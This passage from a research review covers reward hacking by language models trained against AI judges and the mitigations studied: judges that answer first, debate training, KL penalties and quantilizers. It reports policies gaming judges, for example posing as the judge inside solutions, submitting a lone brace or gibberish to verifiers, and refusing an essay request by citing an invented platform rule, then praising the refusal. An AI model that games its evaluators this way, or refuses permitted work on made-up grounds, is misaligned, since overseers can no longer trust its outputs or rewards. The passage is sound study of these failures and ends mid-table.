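Long training usually fails without outside information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, describes a comparison of rewards that models derive from their own outputs. All of these rewards eventually failed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

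Developers can also train the judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its training alternates between improving the checking and using the checking to improve the writing. The training also includes a check on whether the faults the model reports are real. The model did well on competition mathematics, which suggests that a model can judge its own work better than Zhou's untrained judge did.

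### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could have caught most of the wrong answers it accepted. The judge, Qwen3-4B, got 93% of the test problems right when it solved them without seeing the policy's answers, compared with 21% when it acted as the policy with its reasoning suppressed. Seeing a finished answer seems to have kept it from using this ability.

When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, the judge still passed 72% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to pass the policy's answer only if they matched. The false positive rate fell from 72% to 1%, although the policy's answer was visible to the judge throughout.

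A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which is about 7% here. The actual false positive rate was 72%, about ten times that limit, so Zhou concludes that the policy's answer influenced the judge's.

Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, a few short paragraphs. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved each problem before judging had its reasoning mode on and could write up to 2,048 tokens. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same token limit.

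The remedy also prevented inflation when used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and across three runs the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, and it changed little even when the answer key supplied the reward.

Having the judge answer first can widen the gap when the judge is too weak for the task. On the coding problems, answering first cut the gap at sixteen samples from 38 points to 23 for the 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

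Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same split with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python programs, and a search repeatedly kept those that scored best on simple tests and in the ratings of a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 in the second scored highly but failed hidden tests. When the judge had to solve the task first, the number fell to zero in both runs.

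On another task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the remedy raised the number of overrated programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of those runs, the programs ended up exactly as correct as the judge's faulty solution. The success on the first task may also have been partly luck, because Opus solved that task in only one of three separate attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it every time and overrated only four of 96 programs without the remedy. General capability was a poor predictor of which judge would resist selection.

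A further risk arises when one model is both policy and judge and its weights keep changing. Majority voting resembles Zhou's remedy, since it rewards an answer for matching the model's most common answer. Majority voting works well at first. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers seldom matched a wrong majority.

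*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that such rewards initially work about as well as an answer key, but that the model may then learn to be consistent instead of correct. A model that gave the same answer to every problem would always agree with itself. In one case from the review, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. Zhou used the remedy as a reward for only two rounds, which is too few to rule out a similar collapse.

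### Essays and judgments of approval

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had already found that a model's scores for its own writing can diverge from human ratings on a task with no answer key. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated this cycle five times, and ran the same experiment with GPT-4. Each essay had three human raters with a background in the humanities, who scored every version by the same criteria.

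GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human raters found that its essays were still improving in the later rounds.

One of the sample essays shows how this can happen. After the judge's feedback called for deeper reflection, the author changed some wording in the opening and added two sentences about lessons in leadership from the experience, directly after the joke that had ended the essay. The judge then raised the essay's depth score from 7 to 9.

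A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores also stopped being statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. These results are more encouraging than Zhou's, where judges that had no part in the training also missed the errors. But the selection pressure was much weaker here, because there were five revisions, no choice among competing drafts and no change to the model's weights.

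Zhou's remedy needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it does not carry over easily to essays, or to predicting what people would approve of on reflection. Two good replies to a moral dilemma may have almost no sentences in common, so a judge that wrote its own reply first would still have to decide whether the other was as good. Gozel excludes subjective tasks for this reason. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to criteria instead of writing a reply, but has not tested this.

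The criteria in the checklists would then have to be good. In one experiment by Dash and colleagues, a separate 20-billion-parameter model applied the checklists. Training raised the policy's IFEval score from 73.9% to 82.4% when a stronger model had written the checklists, but only to 75.1% when the policy had written its own.

Some questions about approval have answers that can be checked for an exact match, such as the yes-or-no question of whether people would approve of a particular policy. But with only two possible answers, any two wrong answers to the same question are identical. A judge that is right 80% of the time would pass 20% of wrong answers if its errors were independent of those made by the model giving the answers. If the same model answers and judges, and makes the same mistakes in both roles, it would pass nearly all wrong answers.

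A judge that commits to a verdict before reading the policy's case is protected from misleading arguments but can't learn from good ones. This is another drawback for these questions, because people reflect partly by listening to arguments and changing their minds.

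## Experiments that vary the judge and the policy separately

When the same model writes and judges the answers, changing its capability changes both the policy and the judge. An experiment with this setup cannot show whether exploitation depends on the judge's own capability or on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Researchers can try to separate these two effects by pairing several judges with several policies.

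If exploitability depends on the judge's lead over the policy, developers can expect a judge and policy of equal capability to stay about as exploitable from one generation of models to the next, because the lead remains zero while both models improve. If it depends on the judge's own quality, such pairs should become less exploitable as models improve.

### Twelve pairings on the same problems

Wang trained two small policies against eight judges whose weights stayed fixed. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and initially solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Wang paired the smaller policy with seven judges and the larger one with five, and ran each of the twelve pairings two to four times without a KL penalty.

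For each pairing, Wang chose a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, then kept that threshold throughout training. Write F₀ for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start, and F for the share it accepts later. The depth of exploitation is

$$h=\frac{F-F_0}{1-F_0}$$

A depth of 0 means training has not made the judge any easier to fool, and a depth of 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table gives the average depth over steps 101 to 150, when it had roughly levelled off, and the typical number of steps before the depth reached one half.

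| Judge | Policy | Initial AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Depth | Steps to half depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 55% → 98% | 0.97 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 0.65 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | about 190 |
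| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 0.41 | 90 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 39 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% | 0.80 | 46 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 44 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 19 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 25 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% | 0.98 | 30 |

The figure of about 190 steps is a statistical estimate because three of the four runs in that pairing ended before depth reached one half.

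No pairing raised average test accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage, and weak judges lowered it sharply. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and to 2% under the smallest OLMo judge. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, both policies ended at their starting accuracy.

Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judge's rewards was due to the judge. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and might not have learned much from any reward in so short a run.

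Accuracy on the training samples rose early in most pairings, which a developer could mistake for learning. In the four such pairings that Wang checked, the policy had mostly become more consistent at giving the answer that was already its most likely one. A policy that samples at random often fails problems that it solves when it always picks the most likely next word. Training reduced those failures without adding much new skill.

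The accepted errors resembled ordinary student mistakes. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Among 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang classified, 127 made their first error in setting up the problem and 54 in the arithmetic. In eleven of the twelve pairings, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected, so a check for padding would have missed them.

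### The judge's quality or its lead?

To measure the judge's lead, Wang compared its AUC with a, the share of problems that the policy solved at the start:

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 2.4 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter one had a gap of 1.5 over the larger policy. The smaller policy reached half depth after 26 steps and the larger one after 90. If the gap determined how quickly a policy reached half depth, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one. Wang had chosen this comparison in advance, and another planned comparison showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 19 steps against 37.

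The factor of 3.5 depends partly on Wang's choice of threshold, because a depth of one half is just above the level at which exploitation of the 7-billion-parameter judge settled. With a threshold of 0.3, the smaller policy still reached it 2.6 times faster. By then the smaller policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats from its starting point, while the larger policy had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats in the two runs with this measurement. OpenAI's figure of roughly 10 nats for typical reinforcement learning falls between these ranges, so the same amount of movement could be safe with one judge and unsafe with another.

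Across all twelve pairings, the depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and of −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Exploitation tended to be shallower with better judges, but the evidence for an effect of the gap was weak. For speed, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

Wang could not formally separate the two explanations, although these figures appear to favor the judge's own quality. The gap is a function of AUC minus a number that depends only on the policy, so the gap and AUC rank the judges identically within each policy. Only the contrast between policies can distinguish the two explanations, and there were just two policies. The difference between the two correlations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat pairings that share a judge or a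 policy as independent.

Holding the judge fixed allows a plainer comparison of the two policies, since four judges were used with both. The larger policy fooled three of the judges slightly or clearly less deeply than the smaller one did, whereas it should have fooled all four more deeply if a judge's smaller lead over the policy made exploitation worse. It appeared to fool the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter judge, a little more deeply, but that difference vanished once Wang corrected for right answers that the marking program had misread. By contrast, replacing the smallest of the three Qwen2.5 judges with the largest reduced the depth of exploitation by more than 0.5 for either policy.

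Both policies were weak, however, and one was only three times the size of the other. The only judge smaller than its policy, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved about as many problems as the policy and came from a different model family. Wang's experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges much less capable than the policy, where the gap in capability might matter more.

### Judges of the same size

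Within each family, the larger judge did better, but size predicted performance poorly across families. Against the same policy, the judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). The OLMo judge did slightly worse than a Qwen judge with fewer than half as many parameters.

AUC explains only part of this. The Llama and OLMo judges started with almost the same AUC, 0.842 and 0.829, but ended 0.18 apart in depth. Against the larger policy, the smallest judge had a slightly higher AUC than the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, yet the policy fooled it sooner and more deeply.

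To find a better early warning, Wang screened eight measurements, all available before training, on the first eight pairings and picked the one that best matched the outcomes. He then trained against three new judges and fixed his predictions before looking at the results. The chosen measurement had an average error of 0.19 in predicted depth, compared with 0.10 for plain AUC. AUC also ranked all three judges correctly, but a random ordering would do that one time in six.

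One reason for the uncertainty may be that an AUC measured before training need not hold for the answers that training makes common.

### A policy that overtakes its judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which the policy overtakes its judge during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The experiment used two of Google's models on competition-style mathematics. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 67% of the test problems itself. The policy, an early version of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

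The judge read each solution without access to the correct answer and gave eight separate verdicts. The reward was the share of verdicts that favoured the policy. Researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run where they trained on it directly.

When the judge alone supplied the reward, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also agreed less and less with the answer key. The policies could have improved further, since training with the answer key as the reward raised accuracy to 77.3%. Unlike the judges in Wang's runs, this judge was good enough to improve accuracy before the decline.

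One crude method the policy used was to insert commentary into its solutions while posing as the judge or as a critic who had checked the work. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the reward from the judge carried over much better. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses tend to be the same from one question to the next, so tricks that exploit them work on new problems too, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question.

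Next they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. The policy exploited this judge faster. But weakening a judge lowers its quality and also widens the policy's lead, so this result fits both explanations that Wang tried to separate.

### Adding a trained critic

Kenton and colleagues' main proposal was to have the policy itself help the judge. In debate training, the policy writes a solution, then acts as a critic and argues against it, and the judge reads both before deciding. If the solution earns a reward of r, the criticism earns 1 − r. Both roles use the same weights, so the critic improves along with the writer.

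Debate raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, which recovers about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points because developers without an answer key cannot directly see when accuracy peaks.

The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate for stability, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions, so slower training could explain some of the delay in exploitation. The results also come from only three runs with the judge alone, four with debate, and one with the answer key.

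The critic exploited the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by capping criticisms at 50, 100 or 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

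Instructing the critic to be fair did not help. The standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did so. By the end it rarely conceded, because it received reward only for winning. It behaved the same way when instructed to argue against every solution.

Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, even with a word limit. Letting the policy reply to the criticism made the judge more reliable, and accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched what the standard judge achieved with a critic alone. However, the policy also learned to argue badly in its replies, using capital letters and accusing the critic of dishonesty.

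A further test suggests that the judge's quality limits how much a critic can help. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the fixed judge of the correct verdict. Persuasion may have been harder because the judge was too inconsistent or too unlikely to change its verdict.

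Two attempts to make the judge's task easier without using a critic both failed. When the judge was shown two solutions to compare, the policy exploited it faster, because the judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness. Asking the policy to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the subsequent decline steeper.

### More accurate judges that policies still exploit

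If exploitation depends on the judge's quality, developers need to know which of its properties to improve. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers, the obvious choice, can be a misleading guide.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers, which compare a final answer with the correct one. This should be much easier than judging without an answer key. A simple program accepted the clear matches, and a language model reviewed the answers the program rejected, because a correct answer may be written differently from the key, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". The policy had 7 billion parameters and the reviewing model had 1.5 billion.

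Fine-tuning the reviewing model on labelled examples raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 rounds of training against the improved model, the reward rose sharply while the true success rate, as measured by GPT-4o, dropped sharply. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish.

The best version of that policy averaged 55.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks. With the original, less accurate reviewer it reached 57.3%, and with the program alone 55.0%. On balance, the reviewer's extra accuracy therefore lowered the policy's score.

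Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers directly on 13 kinds of bogus answer. The original verifier accepted symbols such as a lone brace 24% of the time, not much less than the fine-tuned version's 30%, although the policy had never exploited this flaw in training. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find it. A training run with no sign of exploitation can therefore mean that the evaluator is sound or only that the policy did not find its errors.

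Larger models generally resisted these attacks better, but skill at mathematics did not protect them. A general-purpose Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the bogus answers on average, while a mathematics-specialized version of the same size accepted 12.0%. When the bogus answer consisted of an explanation, the specialized model accepted it 38% of the time and the general one never did.

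One verifier withstood both the direct attacks and a full training run. It had only 3 billion parameters and was trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to manipulate, because a bogus answer can influence the reasoning that leads to the verdict. This is the clearest case here of a judge that the policy failed to exploit, but the judge was given the correct answer.

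The link between accuracy and usefulness was also weak in story writing, where no correct answer exists. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones led to stories that the gold model rated higher, and this continued well beyond the policy's size. The trend did not change at the point where the judge and policy were equally large, which agrees with the earlier finding for trained reward models.

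Making the judge more accurate improved the policy less reliably than making the judge larger. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its agreement with the gold model from 60% to 83%. The policy trained against this judge reached a higher peak than one trained against the untrained judge, but then declined to a lower gold rating (501 versus 542). In a separate test, half-trained reasoning judges sometimes produced better policies than fully trained judges, even though the latter were more accurate.

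### Judges that reason before deciding

The experiments seem to disagree on whether a judge should reason before giving a verdict. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet verdict-only judges led to better-rated stories in seven of eight matched comparisons. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, but a complication makes it less encouraging than it first appears.

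The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. Its scores, from 0 to 9, were used to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were then trained for up to 1,200 steps to answer general user requests.

Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason eventually exploited it. The policies' scores from their own judge came close to the maximum while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge, up to 3.5 times the size of its policy, did not prevent the decline. Giving that judge a checklist that the gold judge wrote for each request did not prevent it either.

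The gold judge's scores kept rising for policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the answers from the policy with the best result, which had 8 billion parameters, and found that it had learned to fool the gold judge as well.

When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused and claimed that a platform rule prohibited such essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and wrote out the invented rule in detail. The gold judge gave this a 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to guard against this trick, but failed.

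The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. When GPT-4.1 scored the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the policy got 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policy had 8 billion parameters and had trained against a judge half its size, but it exploited errors in the judgment of much more capable models that it had never trained against.

The judges' training may explain this. The reasoning judges learned by copying the gold judge's reasoning, so they may have learned to miss some of the same flaws. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges only to reach the right score, policies exploited those judges in ways the gold judge detected. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were also trained only on whether their verdicts were correct, which may explain much of the apparent disagreement.

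Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers again failed to predict the results of training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, higher than the 85.9 of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Yet the gold judge's ratings fell for policies trained against the larger judge and rose for policies trained against the smaller one, partly through deception.

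This experiment comes closer than the mathematics ones to judging what people would approve of on reflection, because the requests had no answer key. It also clearly shows how an error shared with the gold judge can be mistaken for quality, since the deceptive policy was a success by the gold scores alone.

### Slower or shallower exploitation

A more capable judge can help by delaying or limiting exploitation. Delay helps only if developers stop in time. With the Gemini models, stopping at the peak would have kept most of the benefit, but finding the peak required the answer key. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, even a much stronger judge gave the wrong signal about whether to continue.

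Shallower exploitation helps even if nobody stops the training. After 100 steps, Wang's best judge accepted only about half of wrong answers, while the worst accepted nearly all of them. But the best judge had accepted about one in five at the start, and a judge that accepts half of wrong answers is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. These levels may not be final, because the smaller policy's exploitation of the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge was still deepening after step 150.

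Greater capability did not eliminate exploitation in any experiment where the judge did not have the correct answer. At least among small models, the evidence suggests that the judge's own quality affects depth more than its lead over the policy does, so matched pairs may become safer as both models improve. How much safer they become depends on qualities that size and accuracy do not measure well, including how the judge handles answers that nobody would have written before training.

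## Penalties, fewer samples and other limits on selection

Even if every evaluator makes errors, developers can limit how hard they select. A set of 16 samples will rarely contain an evaluator error that occurs once in a million answers, and a policy that stays close to its starting point mostly gives ordinary answers, which evaluators tend to score accurately.

Diminishing returns strengthen this reply. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so the risk from a rare error grows roughly in proportion to n, while the benefit of selection usually grows far more slowly. In the model with small normal errors on every answer, best-of-16 improves quality by 1.25 and best-of-1,000 by 2.3, so stopping at 16 keeps more than half of the benefit with about one-sixtieth of the risk.

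Taking fewer samples does little to prevent errors the evaluator makes often. Zhou's smallest coding judge passed about 45% of its own wrong programs, and 16 samples were enough to make its verdicts nearly worthless. But when n is small, the evaluator only has to be reliable on answers that the policy gives fairly often. A capable evaluator is much more likely to do that than to judge every possible answer correctly.

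The limit applies to good answers too. If one answer in a million contains a brilliant idea, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, even with a perfect evaluator. In tests by Yano and colleagues, stopping at 32 samples instead of 8,192 would have lowered accuracy by six points.

### KL penalties as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain why training should penalize distance from the original policy. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected score gives the single top-scoring answer every time, which they call distribution collapse. This would happen even with a perfect evaluator, because the objective without the penalty doesn't reward variety. With an imperfect evaluator, the policy may also collapse onto an overrated answer.

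With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original policy as the prior belief, the score as evidence and the optimized policy as the updated belief. A smaller β treats each point of score as stronger evidence, which means trusting the evaluator more.

The comparison also reveals a weakness in the penalized optimum. A careful reasoner doubts a fallible witness who makes an implausible claim. If an evaluator gives top marks to one in every 1,000 bad answers, a top mark should multiply the odds that an answer is good by at most 1,000. The penalized optimum has no such limit, because every extra point of score counts as the same amount of evidence. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given. They acknowledge that policies can exploit its weaknesses and that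 their framework offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that explicit penalties often differ little from stopping when the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence. In theory, a penalty also gives no protection when errors make the score heavy-tailed, because some policies can then reach enormous scores with almost no KL divergence.

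### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping works best near the peak of true quality, but the proxy score keeps rising past that peak. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the sample size at which best-of-n quality starts to fall may be impossible to know, especially for an individual prompt.

Relying on the score of a stronger judge is risky, because the policy that Liu and colleagues trained learned to fool its gold judge too. Reusing a KL limit from an earlier project is also risky, because Wang's two policies reached the same depth of exploitation at very different KL divergences.

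Correct labels would show whether a policy's accuracy has declined, but detecting a small decline takes many of them. If a policy is right about 70% of the time, a drop of two percentage points between two checkpoints equals twice the standard error of the difference only with about 4,200 labelled answers from each checkpoint. A drop of five points needs about 670 from each. If the labels must reflect what people would approve of on reflection, people have to reflect on every answer, and they may still get it wrong.

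A developer can instead stop well before any plausible peak. In the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, stopping at half the peak's distance d keeps three quarters of the maximum gain. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak lies near 200 billion samples, but about 1,400 samples give three quarters of the gain. A developer who knows roughly where the peak is can therefore stop early and still get most of the gain. The exact stopping point also matters less with methods that flatten the decline after the peak, as debate training did by keeping accuracy near its peak for longer.

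### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits selection and whose guarantee holds no matter how wrong the evaluator is. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the design. The motivating example is an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person or an unoptimized policy would take. It ranks these actions by proxy score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their original probabilities. For example, a 10% quantilizer samples from the best-scoring tenth.

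The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer divides each answer's original probability π₀(y) by q, and it gives all other answers a probability of zero. Its probability Q(y) is therefore never more than π₀(y)/q. If c(y) is the harm an answer does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\sum_y \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}\,c(y)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

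A quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose again that one answer in 10,000 contains an error that the evaluator scores above every good answer, and each error costs $1,000. The base policy then costs 10 cents per answer on average. Regardless of computing power, a 1% quantilizer returns the error once in 100 answers, at an average cost of $10 per answer, and a 10% quantilizer returns it once in 1,000, at an average cost of $1.

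A KL limit is much weaker than a quantilizer's cap. The 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base policy. A limit of 4.6 nats would allow a policy to make the same error more than half the time, since raising its probability to one half takes only 3.9 nats. KL divergence averages over answers, so a policy can make one answer far more likely and stay within the limit if the rest change little. The 1% quantilizer caps the increase in each answer's probability at a factor of 100. Best-of-100 has the same cap, but the cap rises with each additional sample.

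A commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* considers Taylor's optimality theorem more important than the basic idea of staying near a safe policy. According to the theorem, no method does better than a quantilizer when all we know about the possible harm is that the base policy's average harm is below some limit.

The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If the base policy causes a million-dollar loss once in a million answers, its average harm is a dollar per answer, and a 1% quantilizer may raise that to $100. The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. An agent that makes ten successive decisions as a 10% quantilizer can make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely. Applying the rule once to complete plans keeps the factor at ten, but the same limit applies to unusually good plans.

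*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting q according to how reliable the evaluator is, so that an agent optimizes less in unfamiliar territory. *When to use quantilization* compares quantilizers with agents that imitate the base distribution. It finds that imitation is best for many reward functions, and that a quantilizer is best when some fairly common actions are much better than typical ones. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem, but a system that already draws many samples can approximate one without training.

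### Choosing at random among the best samples

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse that approximation. The system draws N samples, ranks them by proxy score, and returns a random one from the top N/M. If M = 16, drawing 16 samples gives ordinary best-of-16, while drawing 1,600 means choosing at random from the top 100. As N grows with M fixed, the method approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M, so extra samples make the cutoff more precise without increasing selection pressure.

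They measure quality by win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the same policy. Let ε be the share of pairs of ordinary answers that the evaluator ranks wrongly. By the evaluator's own scores, the selected answer wins with probability 1 − 1/(2M) when N is large. No answer becomes more than M times as likely, so the evaluator is wrong about at most a share Mε of these comparisons. Hence

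$$\text{true win rate}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{2M}-M\varepsilon$$

The guarantee is strongest at M = 1/√(2ε), where it equals 1 − √(2ε).

| Pairs ranked wrongly | Best M | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 | 96% |
| 1% | 7 | 86% |
| 5% | 3 | 68% |
| 12.5% | 2 | 50% |

An evaluator that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore safely support only roughly three times the selection pressure. If an evaluator ranks more than one pair in eight wrongly, the worst-case guarantee is no better than choosing at random. The gold model that matched 75% of human preferences would fall well short of that standard, although disagreement among people explains part of the gap.

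Sriraman and Block also prove that ordinary best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate when the developer chooses n well. They expect it to remain the usual method where quality does not have to be maintained as N grows, because their variant still requires someone to choose M. However, win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as one that is slightly worse than average, so a high win rate is compatible with serious harm.

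### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues study average quality instead of win rate. They measure the evaluator's error by ε, here the root-mean-square difference between its scores and true quality on the policy's ordinary answers. They also define coverage, C, as the average factor by which a better policy would raise the probability of the answers it gives. If 1% of the original policy's ordinary answers are right, and the better policy gives only those right answers, in the same proportions, C is 100. Confusingly, a high C means the original policy covers good answers poorly.

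The same figure limits how much the evaluator's errors can grow under selection. The evaluator's average error on a policy's answers is at most √C·ε, where C now describes that policy. For best-of-n with continuous scores, C is about n/2. Take the error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, and suppose the evaluator overrates it by 1 and scores everything else correctly. Then ε is 0.01. At n = 100, the bound is 0.07 and the actual value is 0.01. At n = 10,000, they are 0.71 and 0.63, so the bound is close to the actual value once n is large enough that the samples are likely to include the error.

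Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that relies only on samples and scores can get within ¼·√C·ε of the better policy's quality. Even an ideal method therefore needs an accurate evaluator or a policy that already gives good answers fairly often. Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. If the evaluator's errors become eight times smaller, the best possible method's worst-case shortfall also becomes eight times smaller, but best-of-n's becomes only about four times smaller, even with the ideal n.

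To reach the limit, the method replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one.

This multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas the one under a KL penalty grows exponentially. In the earlier example, an answer that started at one in a million and scored 14β above all others ended up with more than half of the total probability under the KL penalty. Under the chi-squared penalty, it becomes only 15 times as likely, or 15 in a million. If scores lie within a range R, no answer can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely. The penalty limits the effect of a high score equally whether or not the answer deserves it.

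Huang and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on grade-school maths. They compared it with best-of-8,192, using four reward models of different sizes. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the policy's unaided answers.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
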